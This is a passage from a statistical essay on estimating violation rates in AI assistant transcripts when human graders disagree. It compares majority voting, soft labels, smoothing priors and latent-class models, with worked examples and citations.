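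When violations are rare, counting every transcript that at least one grader flags as a violation includes many mistaken flags. In System A, at least one of three graders flags 105 transcripts per 10,000, and about 30 of those are clean. With five graders, 49 of the 143 flagged transcripts are clean. With an unlimited panel, every transcript would count as a violation, because each has some chance of a mistaken flag. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* makes a similar point about medical tests, where adding more tests to a fixed rule for combining them can make the combined result less accurate.

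Requiring unanimity, by contrast, undercounts violations. Three graders all flag a clear violation only 86% of the time, and five do so only 77% of the time, because one grader's mistake is enough to clear the transcript. As the panel grows, the measured rate approaches zero.

Dropping split cases spares the auditor from deciding who is right, but in System A it removes most of the contested transcripts and counts nearly all the others as acceptable. It removes 94 of every 10,000 transcripts, of which about 63 are contested, 30 are clean transcripts with one mistaken flag, and one or two are clear violations. The three graders happen to agree about the other 37 contested transcripts, accepting 34 and flagging 3. The reported rate, 0.11%, therefore describes only transcripts on which all three graders agreed.

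When violations are rare, this loss is easy to miss because 99% of the transcripts remain. It is much more visible when raters disagree often. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) tried excluding participants on whom too few of the model raters agreed. Requiring unanimity left fewer than 3% of participants.

Selecting cases with high agreement can still make sense if the aim is not to estimate a rate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark at Anthropic to test whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals as well as experienced researchers can. They recruited ten researchers and assigned four to each group of three proposals. The researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

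The benchmark keeps a pair of proposals only if one researcher reported strong confidence about both after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference becomes the correct answer. Each proposal can appear in at most ten pairs, and 92 pairs remain. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these answers 77% of the time.

Across all confidence levels, agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 53% before discussion, barely better than chance, and 49% after it. Agreement was 68% for judgements made with strong confidence after discussion, but discussion alone did not produce that gain. Two panel members who talk until they agree may therefore be no closer to the wider pool's verdict than they were before.

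The filter gives Baig and colleagues clearer answers to test models against. It would be unsuitable for estimating what share of all proposals are good, because whether a proposal stays in the benchmark depends on how confident a researcher was and how far apart the scores were. An auditor who estimated a violation rate from only high-confidence transcripts would have the same problem.

### What a vote removes

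The best argument for voting is that it removes independent mistakes. In every 10,000 transcripts from System A, a single grader mistakenly flags about ten clean ones. A panel of three makes that mistake about once in 340,000 transcripts. The panel also misses fewer than 1% of the clear violations, compared with 5% for a single grader.

This makes the majority rate very stable when graders are careless. With three graders, if the chance that each mistakenly flags a clean transcript triples from 0.001 to 0.003, the majority rate rises only from 0.316% to 0.318%. The expected-grader rate rises from 0.49% to 0.69%, and the any-grader rate from 1.05% to 1.64%.

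Voting affects contested transcripts as well. Moving from one grader to three lowers the number of flagged transcripts in System A from 49 to 32 per 10,000. About ten of the lost flags were on clean transcripts and about eight on contested ones, partly offset by a small gain in flags on clear violations. Three graders already remove almost all mistaken flags on clean transcripts, so nearly all of the further fall to 26 with five graders comes from contested transcripts. Adding graders beyond three therefore corrects few errors in this example and mostly gives less weight to the minority's reading.

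The protection also depends on graders making mistakes independently. Suppose one clean transcript in a thousand contains a passage that every grader misreads, and graders make no mistakes on the other clean transcripts. Each grader still flags 0.1% of clean transcripts by mistake, but they now all flag the same ones, so adding graders cannot remove these errors. System A's majority rate rises from 0.32% to 0.41%.

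In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied a shared error that is especially relevant to rare violations. People tend to miss things more often when they are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In one of the experiments they analysed, students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individual students missed 51.1% of those images on average.

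The researchers then simulated votes by drawing groups of one, three, five and seven judgements on each image. In most conditions larger groups made fewer errors, but with 10% cancerous cells the miss rate went up as the groups grew. The formula for a panel of three explains why. If each student has a probability *p* of recognising a cancerous cell, a vote improves on one student only when *p* is above one half. When *p* is below one half, each student is more likely to miss the cell than recognise it, and a majority vote is even more likely to miss it.

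The students were not experts, and experienced graders may do better. Still, 10% is a hundred times the share of clear violations in System A, so an auditor should check how often graders miss known violations mixed into ordinary traffic. If the graders miss more than half of them, a majority vote of a larger panel will miss even more.

### What a vote hides

A majority vote counts a two-to-one split the same as a unanimous verdict. A panel of three flags 32 of every 10,000 transcripts from System A, and about 20 of those 32 have a dissenting grader. A system with 32 undisputed violations per 10,000 would have the same rate. Bazaid and Zubiaga point out that a model whose label matches the dissenter's is counted as wrong.

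A majority vote discards real disagreement as well as slips. The crowdworkers who labelled HateXplain often highlighted the same words and still chose different labels. Some people are also outvoted much more often than others. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared individual annotators with the majority on several tasks. For labels of joy, most annotators agreed with the majority at a similar rate. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had very low agreement with the majority, with a kappa below 0.3. Some of them may have misunderstood the task, but a third of the pool is a lot to dismiss for that reason.

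*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) adds that outvoted annotators may know something the majority does not. It cites a study of tweets about gangs in which annotators from the communities under discussion drew on their own experience and judged the tweets differently from graduate researchers. On an ordinary crowdsourcing platform, such annotators would be a small minority and would lose most votes.

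They also note that voting can produce inconsistent labels. If different people judge two sentences that contain the same offensive phrase, the majority vote may label only one of them hate speech. On System A's contested transcripts, two newly drawn panels of three would reach opposite verdicts on the same transcript 34% of the time, even if no grader made a slip.

Resnick and colleagues conclude that scoring a classifier against a majority vote is justified only if every item has an objectively correct label and a mistake on a borderline item does as much harm as a mistake on an obvious one. They also prove that, even when both conditions hold, no finite panel is guaranteed to give the same score as the correct labels. Their argument concerns classifiers, but the first condition also matters for violation rates, because a majority vote cannot identify the correct label for a contested transcript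 that has none.

Forcing a verdict can distort results even when every case has a correct answer. In *Forcing dichotomous disease classification from reference standards leads to bias*, Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2019) simulated expert panels that had to declare each patient diseased or healthy based on several imperfect tests. The researchers used the panels' decisions to estimate the accuracy of a new test. When the diagnosis was uncertain, this estimate was likely to be biased. The size and direction of the bias depended on how common the disease was, how good the experts' tests were and how accurate the new test was.

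An earlier abstract of the work, in the proceedings of *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*, describes a basic scenario. One patient in five has the disease, and the experts see the results of four tests, each of which is right for 70% of diseased patients and 70% of healthy ones. For every pattern of results, the simulation calculates the exact probability of disease and classifies the patient as diseased if that probability is above one half.

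The same rule can badly distort a rate, as a calculation with these four tests shows, assuming that their errors are independent.

| True share with the disease | Positive tests needed for a probability above one half | Share the panel classifies as diseased |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 of 4 | 19.7% |
| 10% | 4 of 4 | 3.1% |
| 1% | Not reachable | 0% |

When 20% of patients have the disease, the panel's total is almost right, but only because its errors cancel out. About a third of the patients it classifies as diseased are healthy. When 1% have the disease, even a patient with four positive tests has only a 23% chance of having it, so the panel classifies everyone as healthy. Each classification is the best available guess about that patient, but together they give a rate of zero. Averaging the patients' probabilities of disease would give exactly 1%.

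More experts would not help, because they would all see the same four results. *Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels* (Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulation to experts who differ in their estimates and are sometimes overconfident. Across 1,944 scenarios, the average error was the same with two, three or ten experts, but better tests reduced it. When the panel used only its highest or lowest estimate, which resembles the any-grader and unanimity rules, larger panels gave more extreme results.

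Kellerhuis and colleagues suggest asking experts to estimate the probability of disease as well as to answer yes or no. Only 5% of the 318 medical studies in the review recorded the experts' remaining uncertainty about each patient.

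## What do soft labels and the expected grader's probability measure?

An auditor can average the graders' verdicts instead of forcing a single verdict on each transcript. The average estimates the expected-grader rate, E[*p*], which is the chance that a grader drawn at random from the pool flags a transcript drawn at random from the system's output. A transcript that 30% of graders would flag adds 0.30 to the count, whereas a majority vote adds either 0 or 1.

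| Kind of transcript | Flag probability *p* | Contribution to System A's rate | Contribution to System B's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear violation | 0.95 | 0.095% | 0.238% |
| Contested | 0.30 | 0.300% | 0.060% |
| Clean | 0.001 | 0.099% | 0.100% |
| Expected-grader rate | | 0.49% | 0.40% |

Each kind of transcript contributes its share of all transcripts multiplied by its flag probability. System A's 100 contested transcripts per 10,000 count as much as 30 transcripts that every grader would flag, and they supply about three fifths of its rate. They make System A rank worse than System B, even though B has two and a half times as many clear violations.

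### Why one grade per transcript is enough

Suppose the auditor draws a transcript at random and gives it to one grader drawn at random. Let *X* be 1 if the grader flags it and 0 otherwise. For any particular transcript, the average value of *X* is *p*, by the definition of *p*. Averaging over transcripts as well gives

E[*X*] = E[*p*].

A single grade per transcript therefore estimates the expected-grader rate without bias. If *k* graders read each transcript, the share who flag it is (*X*₁ + … + *X*ₖ)/*k*, and its average for a given transcript is *kp*/*k* = *p*. An audit with one grader per transcript thus estimates the same quantity as an audit with fifteen. Adding graders makes the estimate more precise but leaves the expected-grader rate at 0.49%, while the majority rate falls from 0.49% to 0.15%.

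The proof holds even when graders' mistakes are correlated, because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages. If graders all misread the same transcripts instead of different ones, the majority rate rises, but the expected-grader rate stays the same.

The proof requires graders to be assigned to transcripts at random. If one person reads every transcript, the audit estimates that person's own rate, and rates can differ greatly between graders. In the melanoma study, one pathologist diagnosed non-invasive melanoma about four times as often as another. The proof also fails if graders can pass difficult transcripts to a senior colleague, because that colleague's verdicts then count more on the transcripts where graders differ.

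### Slips and the choice of pool

Mistaken flags on clean transcripts account for a fifth of System A's expected-grader rate. The chance of a mistaken flag on each clean transcript is only 0.001, but 9,890 of every 10,000 transcripts are clean, so the rate would rise to 0.69% if graders made such mistakes three times as often.

Careless grading does less damage when an auditor compares two systems graded by the same pool. The same carelessness also raises System B's rate, from 0.40% to 0.60%, so the gap between the systems stays at about 0.10 percentage points. The error doesn't cancel in this way when a developer compares a single rate with a fixed release threshold.

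Checking for these slips takes little work when flags are rare. With one grade per transcript, an audit of 10,000 transcripts from System A produces about 49 flags, and about ten of them are mistakes on clean transcripts. If the graders reread their flags and withdrew those ten, the rate would fall to about 0.40%. The auditor would have to ask them to withdraw only flags they consider mistaken. Otherwise, graders who find both verdicts reasonable might also withdraw flags on contested transcripts, and the audit would estimate a different quantity.

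The expected-grader rate also depends on the pool of graders. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, defines the probability of a label relative to a population of annotators, a guideline, a context and a set of possible labels. The same definition works for *p*. Suppose 30% of the pool learned the sales norm as "do not press customers" and the other 70% as "do not lie to close a sale", and all the contested transcripts resemble the one in which the assistant presses hard but says only true things. Each contested transcript would then have a *p* of 0.30. If a new pool were split evenly between the two readings, *p* would be 0.50 for each of these transcripts and System A's rate would be 0.69%.

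Careless graders produced this same figure. If the rate rises from 0.49% to 0.69%, an auditor cannot tell from the rate alone whether graders are making more careless mistakes, a different group of people has joined the pool, or the system has become worse.

### Soft labels are estimates of *p*

A transcript's soft label is usually the fraction of its graders who flagged it. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) describes such labels as approximating an underlying distribution through repeated annotation. With three graders, the soft label of a transcript with *p* = 0.30 can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and it typically differs from *p* by about 0.26. With 100 graders, the typical error is still about 0.05.

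*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) studies how many graders are enough. It starts with 100 annotators per item, builds soft labels from random subsets of 3 to 50 of them, and measures how much of the benefit of the full set remains. How many graders an audit needs depends on what the auditor does with the labels. If three graders read each transcript from System A, the soft labels would be distributed as follows.

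| Soft label | Clear violations | Contested | Clean | Total per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 34.3 | 9,860.4 | 9,894.7 |
| 1/3 | 0.1 | 44.1 | 29.6 | 73.8 |
| 2/3 | 1.4 | 18.9 | 0.0 | 20.3 |
| 1 | 8.6 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 11.3 |

These labels average 0.49%, exactly the expected-grader rate. Individual labels are often far from *p*, but the errors above and below *p* cancel in the average.

They do not cancel when the auditor applies a cutoff. With a cutoff of one half, the threshold share is 0.10%, but 0.32% of transcripts have a soft label above one half. Applying this cutoff to soft labels is the same as taking a majority vote.

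With a lower cutoff, the share of soft labels above it can be close to the threshold share even though some transcripts are misclassified. At a cutoff of 0.25, System A's threshold share is 1.10%, since both the clear violations and the contested transcripts exceed the cutoff. The share of soft labels above 0.25 is 1.05%, but it leaves out 34 contested transcripts that nobody flagged and includes 30 clean ones that somebody flagged by mistake.

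Guerdan and colleagues apply their cutoff to the distribution of ratings that the whole population of raters would give, not to a few observed ratings. They contrast this with prediction-powered inference, which combines human ratings with a model's. That method treats a single human rating of each item as the correct label and averages these labels. If raters are assigned at random, the average estimates the expected-grader rate, whereas Guerdan and colleagues define prevalence as a threshold share. An auditor can estimate the average from one grade per transcript, but needs information about how *p* varies to estimate the threshold share.

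Any measure that depends on the spread of *p* has the same problem. Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, study the chance that two annotators give an item different labels. For a yes-or-no question this is 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 0.42 for a contested transcript. They prove that putting the observed fractions into such a formula underestimates the true value on average. With three graders the average result is 0.28, two thirds of the true value, because three people can agree by chance on a transcript that the wider pool disagrees about.

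### What a few verdicts can reveal about *p*

Grading more transcripts does not fully solve the problem. With *k* graders per transcript, an auditor can learn how often one grader flags a transcript, how often two both flag it, and so on up to *k*. These frequencies are E[*p*], E[*p*²], …, E[*p*ᵏ], the first *k* moments of the distribution of *p*. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) shows that *k* verdicts per item carry no information beyond these moments. Two populations with the same first *k* moments would therefore produce the same pattern of verdicts, no matter how many transcripts were graded.

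Their method of estimating the moments counts groups of graders who all flag the same transcript. With three graders, a transcript with two flags contains three pairs of graders, one of which is a pair of flags. A transcript with three flags contains only pairs of flags. In System A, the estimate of E[*p*²] is therefore

(20.3 × 1/3 + 11.3) / 10,000 = 0.0018,

which is correct. The estimate of E[*p*³] is the share of transcripts with three flags, or 0.0011.

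The second moment, E[*p*²], limits how large the threshold share can be. Every transcript with *p* of at least one half has a *p*² of at least one quarter. If *s* is the share of such transcripts, E[*p*²] is at least *s*/4, so *s* is at most 4 × 0.0018, or 0.72%. The true value is 0.10%.

With only two graders per transcript, the auditor could not narrow this down much, because very different populations fit the same verdicts:

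- In one, 1.35% of transcripts have a *p* of 0.365 and no grader would ever flag the rest. No transcript reaches one half, so the threshold share is zero.
- In the other, 0.72% of transcripts have a *p* of one half and the rest have a *p* of about 0.0013. The share at or above one half is 0.72%.

Both have the same E[*p*] and E[*p*²] as System A. Adding graders rules out some of these alternatives, and the table gives the full range of threshold shares that remain possible with unlimited transcripts.

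| Graders per transcript | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.99% |
| 2 | 0% | 0.72% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 0.58% |
| 4 | 0.07% | 0.39% |
| 5 | 0.07% | 0.35% |

Adding a sixth grader per transcript would determine the distribution of *p* in System A, but only because *p* takes just three values there. The average of (*p* − 0.95)²(*p* − 0.30)²(*p* − 0.001)² depends on the first six moments of *p*, and in System A it is zero. Since a square is never negative, *p* can only be 0.95, 0.30 or 0.001. In a real system, where *p* probably varies continuously, some uncertainty would remain. A finite sample adds more, since an audit of 10,000 transcripts would estimate E[*p*³] from about eleven cases.

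F. M. Lord studied the same mathematical problem in the 1960s for psychological tests, where each person has an unknown probability of answering a question correctly and answers only a few questions. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) analyses a method that searches all possible distributions of *p* for the one that makes the observed counts most likely. When there are very many items with few verdicts each, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/*k*, while the error of the raw fractions shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*k*, however many items there are.

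These improvements are large in general, but they guarantee little about rare violations. Vinayak and colleagues measure error as the average distance that values of *p* would have to move to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. By this measure, System A is only 0.005 away from a system in which nobody ever flags anything. Tian and colleagues prove that, for some distributions, no method can achieve an expected error below 1/(4*k*), which is 0.05 with five graders, or ten times System A's expected-grader rate. Vinayak and colleagues also point out that many distributions may fit the counts equally well, so if software returns a single distribution, it may not be the only plausible one.

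Analysts often narrow the possibilities by assuming that *p* follows a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. The first two moments determine both:

- *a* + *b* = E[*p*](1 − E[*p*]) / Var(*p*) − 1
- *a* = E[*p*](*a* + *b*)

For System A, *a* is about 0.0087 and *b* is about 1.754. The fitted curve puts 0.22% of transcripts above one half, more than twice the true share. For System B, it puts 0.33% above one half, while the true share is 0.25%. The fit ranks the two systems correctly but overestimates how common such transcripts are, because a smooth curve cannot reproduce separate clusters at 0.30 and 0.95.

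The auditor would have trouble noticing the poor fit. With three graders per transcript, the fitted curve predicts 9.6 unanimous flags per 10,000 transcripts, and the true average is 11.3. Chance alone often produces a larger difference in a sample of 10,000.

### The smoothing trap

A soft label of 0 from three graders does not mean that nobody in the pool would flag the transcript. Analysts often allow for this by adding one imaginary flag and one imaginary acceptance to every item:

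smoothed label = (flags + 1) / (graders + 2).

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, a study of anti-immigrant comments on TikTok. They had three to six graders for each of their 1,200 test comments and used the smoothed labels to check whether their comparison of classifiers held up after accounting for disagreement.

The formula greatly overestimates the rate of a rare violation. A transcript that none of three graders flagged gets a label of 1/5, or 0.20. Nearly all of System A's transcripts get this label, so the smoothed labels average 20.3%, although the expected-grader rate is 0.49%. In an audit of 10,000 transcripts, the graders would give about 148 flags, and the formula would add 10,000 that no grader gave.

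The average smoothed label approaches the true rate slowly as graders are added. It is still 14.6% with five graders and 1.5% with 100. The auditor would need about 2,000 graders per transcript to bring it within a tenth of the true rate.

The formula corresponds to a uniform prior, which assumes before anyone reads the transcript that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The average transcript would then have a 50% chance of being flagged. That is a very strong and wrong assumption about a population in which violations are rare, even though it may look neutral for one transcript. Klugmann and Kondermann use a similar uniform prior as a compromise, but warn that the choice of prior can matter greatly when there are few labels and that no prior is best in every case.

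In the TikTok study, the formula lowered the classifiers' scores without changing the main comparison. On F1, a standard measure of classifier accuracy with a maximum of 1, they scored 0.69 to 0.77 against majority labels and 0.60 to 0.63 against smoothed ones. Part of this drop comes from the formula itself, because a comment that all three graders accept gets a smoothed label of 0.20, and a classifier that also accepts it counts as one fifth wrong. Under both sets of labels, classifiers trained on all of GPT-5.2's labels beat those trained on human labels for the same three of four base models. An error that affects every classifier can leave their ranking unchanged, but if an audit reports the average label, that figure includes the error.

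The auditor can correct this by fitting the prior to the data, an approach called empirical Bayes. The auditor estimates *a* and *b* from all the transcripts, as above, and then calculates (flags + *a*) / (graders + *a* + *b*) for each transcript. For each number of flags, the table compares the result for System A with the true average of *p* among transcripts with that many flags.

| Flags from three graders | Raw soft label | (flags + 1) / (graders + 2) | Fitted beta prior | True average *p* |
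|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Average over all transcripts | 0.49% | 20.3% | 0.49% | 0.49% |

The fitted labels average exactly 0.49% because the prior's mean equals the observed rate of flags. For individual transcripts, they are closer to the truth than the raw labels, especially when a transcript has one or two flags. But an auditor who wants only the expected-grader rate doesn't need them, since the raw labels already have the right average.

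For other quantities, the result still depends on the kind of prior. Inoshita analysed GoEmotions, a collection of online comments with about three annotators each, and estimated how often even the best possible predictor would disagree with a randomly chosen annotator about whether a comment expresses a given emotion. This rate depends on the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p* for each comment and emotion. The estimate was 2.7% with raw fractions, 3.7% with a beta prior fitted to the data, and 11.2% with an estimator designed for small samples. For questions with more than two answers, Inoshita used a mixture of priors because a single one could not represent both near-unanimous and divided comments. System A has the same problem on a smaller scale.

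### Is the distribution of labels the right target?

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is "the correct learning target, not a noisy estimate of it". On this view, a model that reports complete certainty about an item that divides people is wrong about that item.

They trained classifiers on three datasets, using either the full distribution of labels or only the majority label. The datasets covered inferences between sentences, the politeness of texts and the objects shown in images, some of them clear and some ambiguous. Training on the full distributions reduced a standard measure of the difference between the models' predictions and the annotators' distributions by 32% on average. The models' uncertainty also tracked human disagreement better. Accuracy rose from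 51.8% to 55.3% on the inference task and did not change significantly on the other two.

The experiments show that models can learn to predict disagreement, which is useful if a developer wants to know how people will react. They are weaker evidence that the distribution is the correct target. A model scores higher on two of the three measures by matching the annotators' distribution, which is what the researchers trained it to do, and it could score well even if much of the disagreement came from slips.

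The claim also equates *p* with the soft label. Elsewhere in the paper, Singh and colleagues call the observed distribution "a far better estimate" than a single vote, which implies that it is still only an estimate of something else. The difference hardly matters for their inference data, which has 100 annotators per item, but it does matter for their politeness data, which averages 6.7.

Even a perfectly measured *p* includes graders' mistakes. Inoshita fitted a model in which annotators sometimes report noise instead of their reading of the text, and estimated that they did so for about 26% of labels in an irony dataset and 15% in an offensiveness dataset. These figures are rough because each item has few labels, so the model cannot fully separate this noise from other estimation errors. Guerdan and colleagues likewise separate raters' errors from the distribution they want to estimate.

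A defender of majority labels can add that some disputed items have a correct answer. Hakimi and colleagues asked an expert to label 120 of the comments in their study without seeing the crowd's verdicts. The expert agreed with the majority on 88% of them, and agreed more closely with individual crowdworkers than the crowdworkers did with one another (kappa of 0.65 against 0.47). Hakimi and colleagues take this as grounds for combining the votes into one label. The results suggest that the crowd and the expert applied roughly the same standard, but a single expert cannot show that everyone who disagreed was mistaken.

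The meaning of System A's expected-grader rate, 0.49%, depends on whether each contested transcript has a correct verdict. If each does, the true violation rate could be anywhere from 0.10%, if none of them are violations, to 1.10%, if all of them are. The expected-grader rate would equal the true rate only if mistaken flags happened to balance missed violations. If there is no single correct verdict, 0.49% still measures how often a qualified person would object to what the system did. It does not count violations, because one hundred transcripts that each draw objections from 30% of graders add as much to the rate as thirty that every grader objects to.

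### Experts who state probabilities

An auditor could ask each grader for a probability instead of inferring *p* from many yes-or-no verdicts, as *Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels* suggests for medical panels. In that paper's simulation, each expert's estimate starts from the exact probability of disease given the four test results, then varies at random or according to a consistent personal tendency. An overconfident expert's estimates also move halfway towards 0 or 1.

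The panel's estimate was the mean, median, lowest or highest of its members' probabilities. The researchers then applied a cutoff of 20%, 50% or 80% to decide who had the disease, and measured a new test's accuracy against these decisions. The cutoff had a large effect. The average squared error in the new test's sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) was 0.014 with a cutoff of 20%, 0.005 with 50% and 0.002 with 80%. In one scenario with the 20% cutoff, a test that actually detected 75% of diseased patients appeared to detect only 59%.

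The simulation therefore shows that stating probabilities does not remove the bias if researchers turn them back into yes-or-no decisions. It does not test using the probabilities directly, which Kellerhuis and colleagues leave to future research. To estimate a rate this way, researchers would average the experts' probabilities, which gives the share of patients with the disease if those probabilities are accurate.

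Accuracy is harder when the condition is rare. In the earlier case, 1% of patients have the disease, and even four positive tests give only a 23% chance of having it. Every correct probability is below one half, so experts who are overconfident in the way the simulation describes would halve all of them and report a rate of 0.5%. Graders of transcripts could just as easily err in the other direction. If they never go below 1%, even for a clean transcript, System A's clean transcripts alone would bring its average to at least 0.99%. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* notes that people often struggle to assign accurate probabilities. Few people have practice telling one chance in a hundred from one in a thousand.

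The auditor also has to specify what the probability refers to. When a doctor gives a 60% probability of disease, a better test might show whether the patient has it. A grader who says 60% about a pushy but truthful sales conversation might mean that they are 60% sure of the correct verdict, that the conversation is fairly bad, or that six in ten colleagues would flag it. Only the last of these estimates *p*. If the auditor explicitly asks for that estimate and graders can predict their colleagues' verdicts, the average answer estimates the expected-grader rate. The auditor can check these predictions by collecting real verdicts on a random sample of the same transcripts.

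## What does a latent-class model measure?

An average of verdicts gives every flag the same weight, whether the grader was careful or careless. A latent-class model tries to correct for this by estimating how often graders make mistakes. It assumes that every transcript has one true class, violation or not, which nobody can observe directly (hence "latent") and which graders report with some error.

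In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the best-known version to measure how often individual observers make mistakes in compiling patient records, even when nobody knows the correct entry.

### One hidden class and an error table for each grader

For yes-or-no verdicts, the model has three kinds of unknowns:

- **π**, the share of transcripts whose true class is "violation".
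- **φ**, each grader's sensitivity, which is the chance that they flag a violation.
- **ψ**, each grader's false-flag rate, which is the chance that they flag a transcript that is not a violation.

Together, φ and ψ make up a grader's error table. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the general version, which allows any number of classes and has a row of error probabilities for each grader and class.

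The model also assumes conditional independence, meaning that among transcripts of the same class, one grader's verdict does not help predict another's. The worked example assumes only that verdicts are independent given the flag probability *p*, which can take any number of values. In a latent-class model with interchangeable graders, *p* can take only two values, φ for every violation and ψ for everything else. A contested transcript with a *p* of 0.30 has to be treated as a member of one of these two classes.

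Under these assumptions, the chance that three graders all flag a randomly chosen transcript is

πφ₁φ₂φ₃ + (1 − π)ψ₁ψ₂ψ₃.

The other patterns of verdicts have similar formulas. The auditor looks for the values of π, φ and ψ that make the observed verdicts most likely.

### The EM algorithm

If the auditor knew which transcripts were violations, they could simply count each grader's mistakes. If they knew how often each grader makes mistakes, they could work out which transcripts were probably violations. At the start they know neither. The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm gets around this by alternating between the two calculations:

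1. Guess the class of each transcript, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate π and each grader's φ and ψ.
3. Use these values and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each transcript is a violation, given who flagged it.
4. Recalculate π, φ and ψ from these probabilities. A transcript with a 16% probability counts as 0.16 of a violation and 0.84 of a non-violation.
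5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the values stop changing.

Suppose three interchangeable graders read each transcript from System A. The majority vote gives a starting violation rate of 0.32%, with a sensitivity of 79% and a false-flag rate of 0.25%. The first round of steps 3 and 4 raises the violation rate to 0.35%, and the second to 0.37%. The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure", eventually settles at 0.46%.

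Pullin and colleagues note that it often produces error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. Their software avoids this by adding prior assumptions. By default, its prior for π has about the same effect as adding three imaginary items to each class. They expect this to have little effect on the estimates of raters' accuracy or items' classes, which are their main interest. But an audit is meant to estimate π, and three imaginary violations would matter a lot when 1,000 transcripts from System A would contain only about five by the model's estimate.

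### Why three graders are the minimum

With *k* graders, the model has 2*k* + 1 unknowns, made up of two error rates for each grader plus π. The frequencies of the 2ᵏ possible verdict patterns must add up to one, so the data supply 2ᵏ − 1 independent numbers.

| Graders | Unknowns | Numbers supplied by the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

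With two graders, very different violation rates can fit the data equally well, even if both graders have the same error rates. For System A, any rate from 0.18% to 1.35% fits. A rate of 0.18% fits if the graders never miss a violation, and a rate of 1.35% fits if they miss 63% of violations but never flag a non-violation.

*Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* reports this problem with 93 samples from infected wounds. When the researchers used only two tests, many sets of values fitted the results almost equally well, and the estimates depended on where the algorithm started. With a third test, they could fit the model.

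Even with three graders, the model has two solutions that fit equally well, because swapping the names of the two classes doesn't change the fit. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, describe the graders as cooperative in one solution and adversarial, meaning wrong more often than right, in the other. The analyst chooses between the solutions by assuming that graders flag violations more often than non-violations.

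### A formula for the violation rate

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, show that no algorithm is needed with three graders, because a formula gives the same answer. Let *p*₁ be the share of transcripts that Grader 1 flags, *p*₁₂ the share that Graders 1 and 2 both flag, and *p*₁₂₃ the share that all three flag. Two quantities measure how strongly the verdicts are associated:

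- Two-way association: *c*₁₂ = *p*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂, and likewise for the other pairs.
- Three-way association: *t* = *p*₁₂₃ − *p*₁₂*p*₃ − *p*₁₃*p*₂ − *p*₂₃*p*₁ + 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃.

The formula compares them in a single number, *V*:

*V* = *t* / √(*c*₁₂*c*₁₃*c*₂₃)

π = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − 1/(4 + *V*²))

The 2005 working paper prints a plus sign inside the root, but that would give rates below 0 or above 1. The minus sign follows from the definitions. Write *d* for the difference φ − ψ, which measures how well a grader separates the two classes. If the model is correct, then

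- *c*₁₂ = π(1 − π)*d*₁*d*₂
- *t* = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)*d*₁*d*₂*d*₃

Dividing *t* by the square root cancels the *d*'s and leaves *V* = (1 − 2π)/√(π(1 − π)). Squaring this and rearranging gives π(1 − π) = 1/(4 + *V*²), and solving for π gives the formula.

Pepe and Janes write that they have no intuitive explanation for why the rate depends only on *V*, but the cancellation suggests one. A grader's accuracy strengthens the two-way and three-way associations, but this effect cancels out of the ratio, which then depends only on how unevenly the transcripts divide between the two classes. *V* is zero if half of the transcripts are violations, and large if violations are rare and the flags therefore cluster on a few transcripts.

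For System A, each *c* is 0.00178 and *t* is 0.00110, so *V* is about 14.7. The formula gives a π of 0.46%, the same value the EM algorithm gives. The sensitivity is 63% and the false-flag rate is 0.2%.

### What the model counts in System A

The estimated rate of 0.46% is about 46 transcripts per 10,000, which falls between the 10 clear violations and the 110 transcripts that are either clear violations or contested. We get the 46 by multiplying the number of transcripts at each flag count by the probability that the model assigns to "violation" at that count, then adding the results.

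| Flags from three graders | Transcripts per 10,000 | Probability of "violation" | Violations counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.3 | more than 0.999 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 20.3 | 0.994 | 20.2 |
| 1 | 73.8 | 0.163 | 12.0 |
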